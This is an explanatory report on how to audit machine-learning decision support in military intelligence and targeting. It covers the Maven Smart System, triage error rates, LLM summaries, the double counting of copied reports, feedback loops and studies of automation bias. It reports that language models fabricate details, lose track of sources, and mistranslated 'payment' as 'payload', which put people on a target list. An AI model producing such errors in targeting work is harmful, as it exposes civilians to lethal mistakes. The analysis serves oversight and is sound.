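# Auditing machine-learning decision support in military intelligence and targeting

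## What are these systems, and what does it mean to audit one?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers detections, rankings or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades. The older kind applies fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. The newer kind uses machine learning. Developers give it examples, such as many thousands of labelled pictures of trucks, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until it sorts new pictures acceptably well. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so reading the code will not reveal whether it is a good one. Finding out requires comparing the system's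 output with what was really there.

Making that comparison properly requires an audit, in which someone independent of the operators examines records and results against stated criteria. This is unusually difficult in military intelligence, because the records are secret and often nobody establishes what was really there. It is also easy to assume the answer in advance, which is why Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support". The word implies that the software helps the people who use it, but in many cases the software appears to diminish their role.

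### From collection to strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines a target as "an entity or object considered for possible engagement or other actions". It may be a building, a person, a piece of equipment or an organisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual for US forces, describes targeting as a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. Planners think in that cycle, but one piece of intelligence is easier to follow from the sensor to the strike as a sequence of eight steps.

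1. Collect. Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts gather imagery and signals, and analysts add open-source material such as social-media posts. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite imagery for the US government), describes plans for software that suggests to managers what to collect next.
2. Detect. Somebody has to find the trucks, radars and buildings in all that material, and this is the step where software does the most. Computer-vision models, which are programs that recognise objects in pictures, now yield "millions of detects" a day, according to Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, a speech by the vice admiral who directed NGA.
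3. Combine. An analyst sets the detection beside other evidence, such as an intercepted call or last month's pictures. Software puts the sources on one map and searches them for patterns.
4. Nominate. A nomination proposes an object, place or person for consideration as a target. It normally opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, plans and legal material. (US doctrine uses the same word again later, when staff put forward a validated target for the priority list.) Software can produce nominations: Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe systems that can propose a person because that person's habits correlate with those of existing suspects.
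5. Vet. Intelligence agencies check the evidence behind the proposed target. In the 2018 doctrine this step is optional. Commanders ask for it when they see a high risk of mistaking what a target is, or when it may have civilian uses too, and the agencies' reply does not bind them.
6. Approve. A board or similar body validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a commander decides whether to attack. The US military maintains that commanders always make this final call, GZERO Media (2026) reports. Software prepares much of what they look at.
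7. Strike. Software proposes which aircraft or other weapon to use, and can carry the order.
8. Assess. Analysts judge what the strike hit and what it achieved, and software can help to estimate the damage.

Time pressure compresses these steps. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to include in a plan, while dynamic targeting covers those they learn of too late. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may describe dynamic targets in less detail before the attack.

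What one can sensibly ask of the software also depends on where it sits in the chain. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets, and argues that a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. The U.S. Air Force manual gives some reason to accept this, because it distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which a sensor can detect, from its functional ones (what it does, and for whom), which people often cannot observe directly and have to infer. For example, a camera can detect a truck, but people may have to infer that the truck belongs to a missile unit. A detector's excellent record on trucks is no assurance that this inference is right.

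### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main platform for this work is the Maven Smart System. The fullest public account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The account draws on public demonstrations, unpublished documents from the contractor Palantir, a data-integration company, and a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The platform came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took its place shortly afterwards and has stayed.

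Reports often confuse two things called Maven. NGA Maven is a programme that produces computer-vision models and detections. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users view those detections alongside other information.

In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 distinct data sources into its version of the platform, according to Manson, as cited by CSIS. CSIS's industry contacts said the number had since grown significantly. Computer-vision models search live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target, and a human analyst is responsible for validating the label. The platform shows detections and other intelligence on one map-based display, along with information on friendly forces and civilian populations. Analysts previously worked across disconnected systems, sometimes from paper printouts. The Pentagon's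 AI chief says the platform replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, form another layer. Palantir's tools let users ask questions in plain English, analyse uploaded documents, and build assistants for particular jobs. One tool helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. A reviewer cannot check a paragraph summarising several thousand yellow boxes at a glance, as they can check a single box against the picture underneath it.

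The platform also pairs weapons with targets. The user selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on work on a faster tool built from software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves.

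The systems' components also change. Anthropic's Claude models had powered the language functions, but the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on their use, and DefenseScoop reported that the department was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October. An audit from that spring might describe a rather different system from the one in use by winter.

Nearly all the figures for Maven's scale come from people who run it, sell it or have interviewed those who do. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven in May 2025, working through more than 35 tools. CSIS gives "more than 20,000" users of the Maven Smart System for the same month, which may not be the same count. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by that September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,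 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps then widened its own access on October 1. Training has had to catch up with this growth. The U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* mentions a standard eight-hour course for operators, then still in development.

Output has also grown. According to CSIS, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Whitworth said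 Army leaders want units to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" on targets in an hour, which would leave each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision.

These are all measures of throughput, which is compatible with any error rate. Whitworth told the audience that the best way to judge a year's work was by how quickly the models run. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. According to GZERO Media, Manson thinks the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. Both views are impressions, and a count of errors before and after the software arrived would do more to settle the matter than further interviews.

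### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, so a mistake causes harm only if someone believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate in the execution phase of the targeting cycle, while decision support can be used at almost any stage. The distinction can depend on a setting. Their example is the US Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target independently. The distinction can also blur when a reviewer habitually approves whatever appears on the screen, because the reviewer then adds very little to the decision.

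### Counting errors

A hypothetical system searches satellite images for mobile missile launchers. In one day it receives 100,000 images, of which 1,000 contain a launcher. The software gives each image a score and flags it for a reviewer if the score reaches a threshold that somebody chose. That day it flags 2,000 images.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
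| Not flagged | 200 | 97,800 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The 1,200 flagged images with no launcher in them are false positives. If everyone further down the chain accepts one, the result could be a strike on a farmer's lorry. The 200 launchers the software missed are false negatives, and no reviewer learns of them.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are what the system says they are: 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of all real cases that the system finds: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are real cases, here 1%. (Plain "accuracy", the share of all images that the system sorts correctly, is close to useless when real cases are this rare. The system scores 98.6%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99%.)

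Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 750 images, 600 of them with launchers. Precision rises to 80% and recall falls to 60%, so reviewers waste less time, but the system misses 400 launchers instead of 200. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed launcher does compared with a false alarm, and engineers cannot determine that from the data.

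Precision falls when prevalence falls, even if the software stays the same. If the system is moved to a region where only 100 images in 100,000 contain a launcher, and it performs exactly as well as before on images with and without launchers, it finds 80 launchers and raises about 1,210 false alarms. Its precision drops from 40% to about 6%. A precision figure from one campaign is therefore a poor guide to precision in the next.

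These calculations require ground truth, the best available record of what each item really was. Ground truth is known in an invented example, but it is hard to get in war, because the launcher drives away or the strike destroys the evidence, and nobody looks again at the 98,000 images that the software did not flag.

### What an audit is

Several other kinds of check go on around these systems, and people sometimes offer one of them when asked for an audit.

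Testing before use measures how a model performs on data that the testers chose. NGA runs an accreditation scheme of this kind for its imagery models and had accredited two by May 2025, according to Whitworth. Such tests are necessary, but their results can stop applying when conditions change. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. If it were trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. An operator might not notice the drop in performance.

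An audit examines how a system and its users performed across a whole body of cases, including those that went well and those that nobody noticed. A legal review, by contrast, determines whether international law forbids a new weapon or a way of using it, but a lawful system can still often be wrong. In live supervision, an officer watches the system at work and can step in, but handles one case at a time and sees only those on the screen. An investigation after harm, such as an inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, works backwards from a known disaster. Even a thorough investigation may not show how often the same mistake happens without a disaster to draw attention to it.

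An auditor needs criteria, records, ground truth, access and independence. Criteria define what counts as good enough, and someone has to set them before the results come in. For the launcher system, one criterion might be a recall of at least 80%. Others can come from the military's own rules. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual of standards for developing targets, which warns that a failure of due diligence can, in extreme cases, damage the United States strategically.

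Records show what the system received, what it displayed and what its users did next. Without them, an auditor has only people's recollections. Ground truth lets the auditor count errors. Access means permission to see the records and the underlying intelligence, as well as practical help such as an account on the right network and somebody to explain the file formats. Independence means that the auditor does not answer to the people who operate the system and would lose nothing by reporting that it works badly. A contractor's evaluation of its own system may be honest but still lack independence.

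### Secrecy

Governments classify information by the harm they expect from its release. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set out three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but they must also need the particular information for an authorised task, a requirement known as "need to know". The most sensitive intelligence is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access.

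This is a practical problem for an auditor as well as a legal barrier. Whitworth says NGA Maven runs across three security domains, which are networks the government keeps separate to protect the information on them. When a recommendation draws on many sources, the evidence for it may be spread across several compartments, and even an auditor with a Top Secret clearance may be unable to read all of it.

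The rules guard sources and methods most closely. These are the people, sensors and techniques that produce intelligence, and they need protection because a source usually stops working once the other side learns of it. An informant risks arrest or death, and an army that discovers which of its radios are being intercepted will change them. Imagery needs the same protection. If the launcher system's operators revealed that most of its 200 misses were under a certain kind of netting, the other side would buy more of it. Even the date and place of one false alarm would confirm that a satellite or drone was watching that spot at that hour.

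Officials also classify more information than they need to or keep it classified for too long, as some of them acknowledge. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) covers one such case. According to a Pentagon memo it reports on, outdated classification and declassification procedures cause "dysfunction", and AI could be part of the solution. Outside researchers work with the information that is public. For the more secret systems in their survey, Wood and colleagues say they had to extrapolate the likely uses of AI from what was available.

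## How does automated triage decide what a human reviewer sees?

Automated triage determines which items a person sees, in what order, and which items nobody ever sees. Armed forces adopted it because people were already failing to look at much of what sensors collected. According to the think tank CSIS, some drones in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed any of the footage. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors* (Burgess, 2026) quotes Greg Davis, whose company sells such software, as saying that the US Navy sometimes doesn't collect data because it knows it can't look at it.

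Comparing triage with a system in which people look at everything would therefore be unfair. Suppose that an improved version of the launcher detector, used in a quieter region, receives 200,000 image tiles (small squares cut from satellite pictures) in a week, and that 400 of them contain a missile launcher. Reviewers have time for 500 tiles. If they picked 500 at random, they would find one launcher on average. When the software picks the tiles, 240 of the 500 contain a launcher, and the reviewers correctly approve 216 of those. This is far better than random selection, but it still misses 184 launchers. What can be done about them depends on where in the process they were missed.

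### From the sensor to the screen

The first omissions happen before any software examines a picture. The 400 launchers in the example are only those that a satellite photographed. Others may have been under cloud, or in a valley that no satellite covered that week, so no count includes them. An auditor can use the collection records to work out which places the satellites missed, but not what was there.

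The data then has to get into the system, and CSIS notes that many sensor platforms use custom formats that aren't easily compatible with one another. Palantir's MetaConstellation, described by Wood and colleagues, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ships' position signals and social-media posts, and any of these feeds can fail separately. If one does, the map may look just like a map of a quiet area. Some software, such as Davis's product, sits between the sensor and the crew member who operates it. If a tool in that position kept only its own detections, nobody could later check the rest of the footage.

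The detector then applies its threshold. Its recall here is 80%, so it flags 320 of the 400 launchers and leaves the other 80 among 198,682 unflagged tiles, or about one in every 2,500. It also mistakenly flags 0.5% of the 199,600 empty tiles (its false-positive rate), which produces 998 false alarms. Of the 1,318 flagged tiles, 24% contain a launcher.

Other cut-offs work in much the same way. Palantir says that MetaConstellation's users can write rules that trigger automatic alerts, so an event that no rule covers triggers no alert. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story by Airwars about technology that the group says advanced militaries already use, describes software that scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. The software classifies anyone who scores seven or more as a member. The main character, Christo, scores seven, so the software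 would not have classified him as a member on the same evidence if the cut-off had been eight.

A detector can also show people things they would otherwise have missed, with good or bad results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were on their way home from working at an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it.

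Next, the system merges detections that seem to concern the same object. Merging too much counts two launchers parked side by side as one, while merging too little counts one launcher in three overlapping pictures as three. (In the example each launcher appears in a single tile, so merging removes none.) Merging also affects how strong the evidence looks. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for this. If the errors of *k* reports are equally variable, normally distributed and correlated to degree *ρ*, the reports count as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Three reports therefore count as three if they are independent (*ρ* = 0), one and a half if *ρ* = 0.5, and one if they are exact copies (*ρ* = 1). Software that ignores the correlation will assign too much confidence to a detection when several sensors were misled in the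 same way, which can push a decoy up the list and a real launcher down it.

The order of that list matters because the reviewers stop at 500. Ranking works well in the example: 48% of the top 500 tiles contain a launcher, against about 10% of the 818 flagged tiles below them. Those 818 still hold 80 launchers, as many as the detector failed to flag. These are probably less typical launchers, since detectors tend to give their highest scores to objects that resemble the training pictures, and a launcher under netting may not. Reviewing every flagged tile would take more than two and a half times as many hours, so staffing acts as a second threshold, although nobody may have discussed it as one. Reviewing the remaining tiles later only partly helps, because by the following week a launcher may have moved.

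Finally, the display determines how much of the evidence accompanies an item. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a retrieval tool that fails to show intelligence about civilian buildings near a proposed target. Somebody may have filed the intelligence correctly, but the person deciding doesn't see it. Holland Michel also warns about software that merges several analyses into one output. When a different person handled each step, each could notice mistakes in the step before. With a single output, the user can do little except decide whether to rely on the system, and an early mistake, such as a misplaced building on a map, can carry through every later step.

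The reviewers in the example approve 216 of the 240 launchers they see, along with 26 of the 260 empty tiles. Some of these errors may come from the way the software's suggestion influences them, but even perfect reviewers would not have found most of the missing launchers:

| Stage | Tiles | Launchers among them | Share of tiles with a launcher | Launchers lost at this stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
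| Received | 200,000 | 400 | 0.2% | – |
| Flagged | 1,318 | 320 | 24% | 80 |
| Shown to reviewers | 500 | 240 | 48% | 80 |
| Approved | 242 | 216 | 89% | 24 |

The system and its reviewers together found only 54% of the launchers. A commander could not learn this by checking the approved tiles, 89% of which were correct. Of the 184 missed launchers, 160 were in the 199,500 tiles that no person saw, so better training for reviewers could recover 24 at most. Someone would have to sample those tiles to estimate even roughly how many launchers they contain.

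### Open-source material

Text goes through similar filters, with the added problem that software often rewrites the evidence as well as selecting it.

Coverage is again the first concern. A tool that reads public posts on a few large platforms misses closed messaging groups, people without phones, and towns where the network is down. Network outages are a particular problem in a war, because the places with the most fighting may produce the fewest posts. Good scores on collected material don't measure these gaps. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, includes a test of seven chatbots on cybersecurity posts from Twitter. GPT-4 sorted the posts into two classes with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) The result is impressive, but it applies only to posts already collected from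 one platform. The survey also finds that researchers have neglected verification and human review, the parts of the work that matter most for reliability.

Language narrows the coverage further. Probasco and colleagues warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to judge the mood of social movements across the Middle East. Mistranslation can also create false evidence. In an interview in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models on intercepted Arabic. She said a model confused a word for "payment" with "payload", and people were put on a target list before somebody caught the mistake. This is a second-hand account of one case, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

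It also illustrates only errors that someone can catch. A mistranslation that makes a message sound threatening puts it in front of a reviewer, who may ask for the original, but one that makes a threatening message sound dull removes it from the queue. Even when a reviewer sees the message, checking the translation requires someone who knows the language. The analyst in the Airwars story can see the original text of an intercepted message but can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is away.

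Summaries save the most reading, and researchers have measured their errors more carefully. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five datasets included very long documents, groups of documents, and texts in many languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing who or what had written it. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT's and Claude's on coherence. Overall, the raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

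Newer versions of these models have come out since, and the gaps may have narrowed. The pattern is still a problem for triage, because readers can easily notice that a summary is coherent but can't see what it omits without the source. An analyst who reads one paragraph instead of 40 reports can't tell if it left out a report that contradicted the rest.

Models can also invent details. *AraHalluEval* (2025) tested 12 models on Arabic questions and summaries, and people checked the output. In the summaries, the most common errors across the models were fabrication and inconsistency with the source text.

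Provenance, the record of where a claim came from, also gets lost. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half the answers had at least one significant problem, a third had serious problems with sourcing, and a fifth had major inaccuracies such as invented or outdated facts. In its press release, the EBU (2025) attributes Gemini's especially bad result (significant problems in 76% of answers) largely to poor sourcing, and reports some improvement on an earlier BBC study. These were consumer products answering open questions. A military tool that summarises a fixed set of files should have an easier job, so the percentages don't apply to it, but it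 probably makes the same kinds of error. An analyst who can't trace a claim to its source also can't tell whether two claims come from the same source.

### One rumour, several reports

Double counting can also occur with text. A false claim on one Telegram channel can spread to a news agency, then to ten newspapers and a thousand posts. An analyst or a program may then count each repetition as separate support for the claim.

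Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in ordinary news by searching 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for overlapping runs of words. The software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. This is probably an undercount, since the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many near-copies were outside it. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 82% were real cases of dependence, mostly agency stories and articles shared between papers with the same owner. The rest shared only boilerplate, such as login pages.

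They then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as confirmation. The models had to judge 80 false claims about invented people, so they could not rely on what they already knew. Given one report, Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims. Given three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 71%. For phi4, a somewhat larger model, the share rose from 21% to 90%. Oddly, both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so copies could raise its rate only slightly.

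Adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story reduced the share of claims Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted from 76% to zero. The note made no significant difference to the two smaller models. Writing such a note requires someone to know that the reports share a source. When the three reports were worded differently and had no note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim.

Deduplication, which removes repeated items, helps against plain copies. The matching software recognised 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none when language models reworded the same 200 articles. The researchers then tried checking whether a later report contains any new names. This separated machine rewrites from independent reports very well, but caught only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that drew on a shared source. In a trial on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims,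 they used both checks to show the model one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9% when the copies were exact, but only to 34% when the copier had reworded the story and added invented details. The method failed completely against sources that collude without copying one another.

Deduplication can also remove too much. Two witnesses who separately saw the same convoy will describe it in similar words, and if the software groups reports by event, the second account disappears. Shao and colleagues show that telling a language model to count each source only once has a similar drawback. They generated 2,976 small puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source supplied three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. Because the researchers controlled how much reports from one source depended on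 each other, they could calculate the correct probability exactly.

When the reports from each source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers got worse because they discarded four useful reports out of six. GPT-6 Luna obeyed in only 165 of the 744, and its answers got slightly better. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends on the model and on how closely the reports are related. Shao and colleagues told the models how closely the reports were related, but in intelligence work often nobody knows this.

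### When detections steer the sensors

In practice, one week's triage can also affect later weeks' results, because a detection is a reason to look at the same place again and reviewers' decisions can become training data for the next version of the software.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out what happens in a simple case of the first kind. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B, and represents the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, goes to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When a ball goes in, the chance that it is one of A's is

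*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>),

where *n* is the number of balls an area already has and *λ* is its true crime rate. Past records multiply the true rate, so an area with more records gains further records faster.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols in the urn model is random rather than even, and the starting balls alone determine the odds. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, for example at 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California, in which the system ended up sending all patrols to the busier of two neighbourhoods, although the true rates would have justified sending 57%.

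The same could happen to satellite passes over two valleys. If analysts find launchers on 10% of passes over the first valley and 11% over the second, and schedule further passes according to past finds, they gradually stop scheduling passes over the first. Its launchers are then missing from the statistics, including the total of 400 used to calculate recall in the example.

Information from elsewhere reduces the distortion but does not remove it completely. In policing, residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, and an intercepted radio call could do the same job for the valleys. Suppose two areas have true rates of 10% and 30%, and residents' reports and patrols' discoveries get equal weight. The first area should get 25% of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 18%. The outside information must also be independent of earlier detections. An intercept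 from an aircraft that went there because of an earlier detection is part of the same loop.

Retraining creates a second loop if developers use the reviewers' decisions from the example as labels. The next version learns from 242 tiles marked "launcher", 26 of them wrongly, and from 258 marked "no launcher", of which 24 contain one. If the developers also assume that unflagged tiles are empty, another 80 launchers enter the training data as examples of empty ground. The new version will tend to miss launchers that resemble those 80. A test that uses the same labels will count this as an improvement, because it treats the missed launchers as correct rejections. This is verification bias, the distortion that arises when people check only what a system flagged.

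Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy for the first loop that filters the software's input without changing the software. If patrols visit one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the operator discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. Giving incidents less weight the more often their area is visited has the same effect. In the paper's simulations, the patrols then settled around the correct proportions, although the results stayed noisy. An armed force could do this with a contractor's system whose workings it can't inspect, provided it kept a record of where the sensors had pointed and how often.

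The remedy assumes that an officer who visits an area discovers crime there at its true rate, and the researchers accept that it may fail otherwise. The equivalent assumption could easily be wrong for launchers. If the crews in one valley use netting that hides the launchers from the detector, every pass over that valley finds nothing, and no weighting can turn zero detections into a correct count.

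## How does a machine's suggestion change the reviewer's judgement?

The reviewers in the launcher example wrongly approved 26 of the 500 tiles they saw and wrongly rejected 24. People also make such mistakes without software, so these totals don't show how the suggestions affected the reviewers' judgement. A suggestion may have led one reviewer to mistake a shadow for a launcher, and helped another notice a launcher under a tree.

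Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. An auditor has to count these errors separately, because a cure for one can aggravate another. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical, for example, might reduce the 26 false approvals and increase the 24 false rejections. (The 160 launchers in tiles that nobody saw belong in none of these counts, since no reviewer had a chance to find them.)

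### Following wrong advice

Few experiments on automation bias have involved soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received a recommendation, and then kept or changed the answer. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no recommendation and the first answer stood.

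The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing and training or was still going through it, and whether the advice was correct.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only when the advice came from an AI, and only in the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to establish the right answer.

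| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row is about twice the second because the percentages have different denominators. The 516 trials seem to include rounds with right advice as well as wrong, since 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would give about 524. The advice was right about half the time, and in those rounds nobody could follow wrong advice. Using a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are more useful to an auditor, who needs to know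 how often a wrong suggestion gets past the person checking it.

The denominator is a bigger problem in the row on right advice. If the advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, then 229 failures to switch means that cadets "rejected" right advice about nine times in ten. Distrust on that scale is hard to believe, and the count probably includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. They nevertheless conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups and that military training did not reduce it, but the counts don't support either conclusion very well.

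The difference in following wrong advice is much more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more discerning, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. In a short quiz, 14% of them answered both questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of people in the original public survey. However, a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the statistical model accounted for which group they belonged to. Trust in AI and practice scores did not predict it either.

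Skill may be part of the answer. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two samples were also tested three years apart, and chatbots became common in between. The 236 cadets were the 45% of those invited who completed the survey, for a little course credit.

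Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had finished its testing and in 4.6% when told that it had not. Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. For the public, the description of the testing made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, so the comparisons are safer to use than the levels.) Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to what they had been told about the adviser. Accreditation will therefore help officers who do the same only if it is honest, and a scheme that passes systems too easily will mislead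 them.

The task was also much simpler than reviewing targets. It had two possible answers, a printed guide to the features and no consequences. Perhaps more importantly, the participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. On the Maven display, the yellow box is already on the picture when the analyst first looks, so the analyst has no independent first judgement to defend. The experiment may therefore understate how much a suggestion influences people at work.

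### Who changes their mind

In the full public survey, Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. They explain that people who know nothing about AI may be wary of it, while people who know a little are overconfident in it and people who know a lot can judge when to rely on it.

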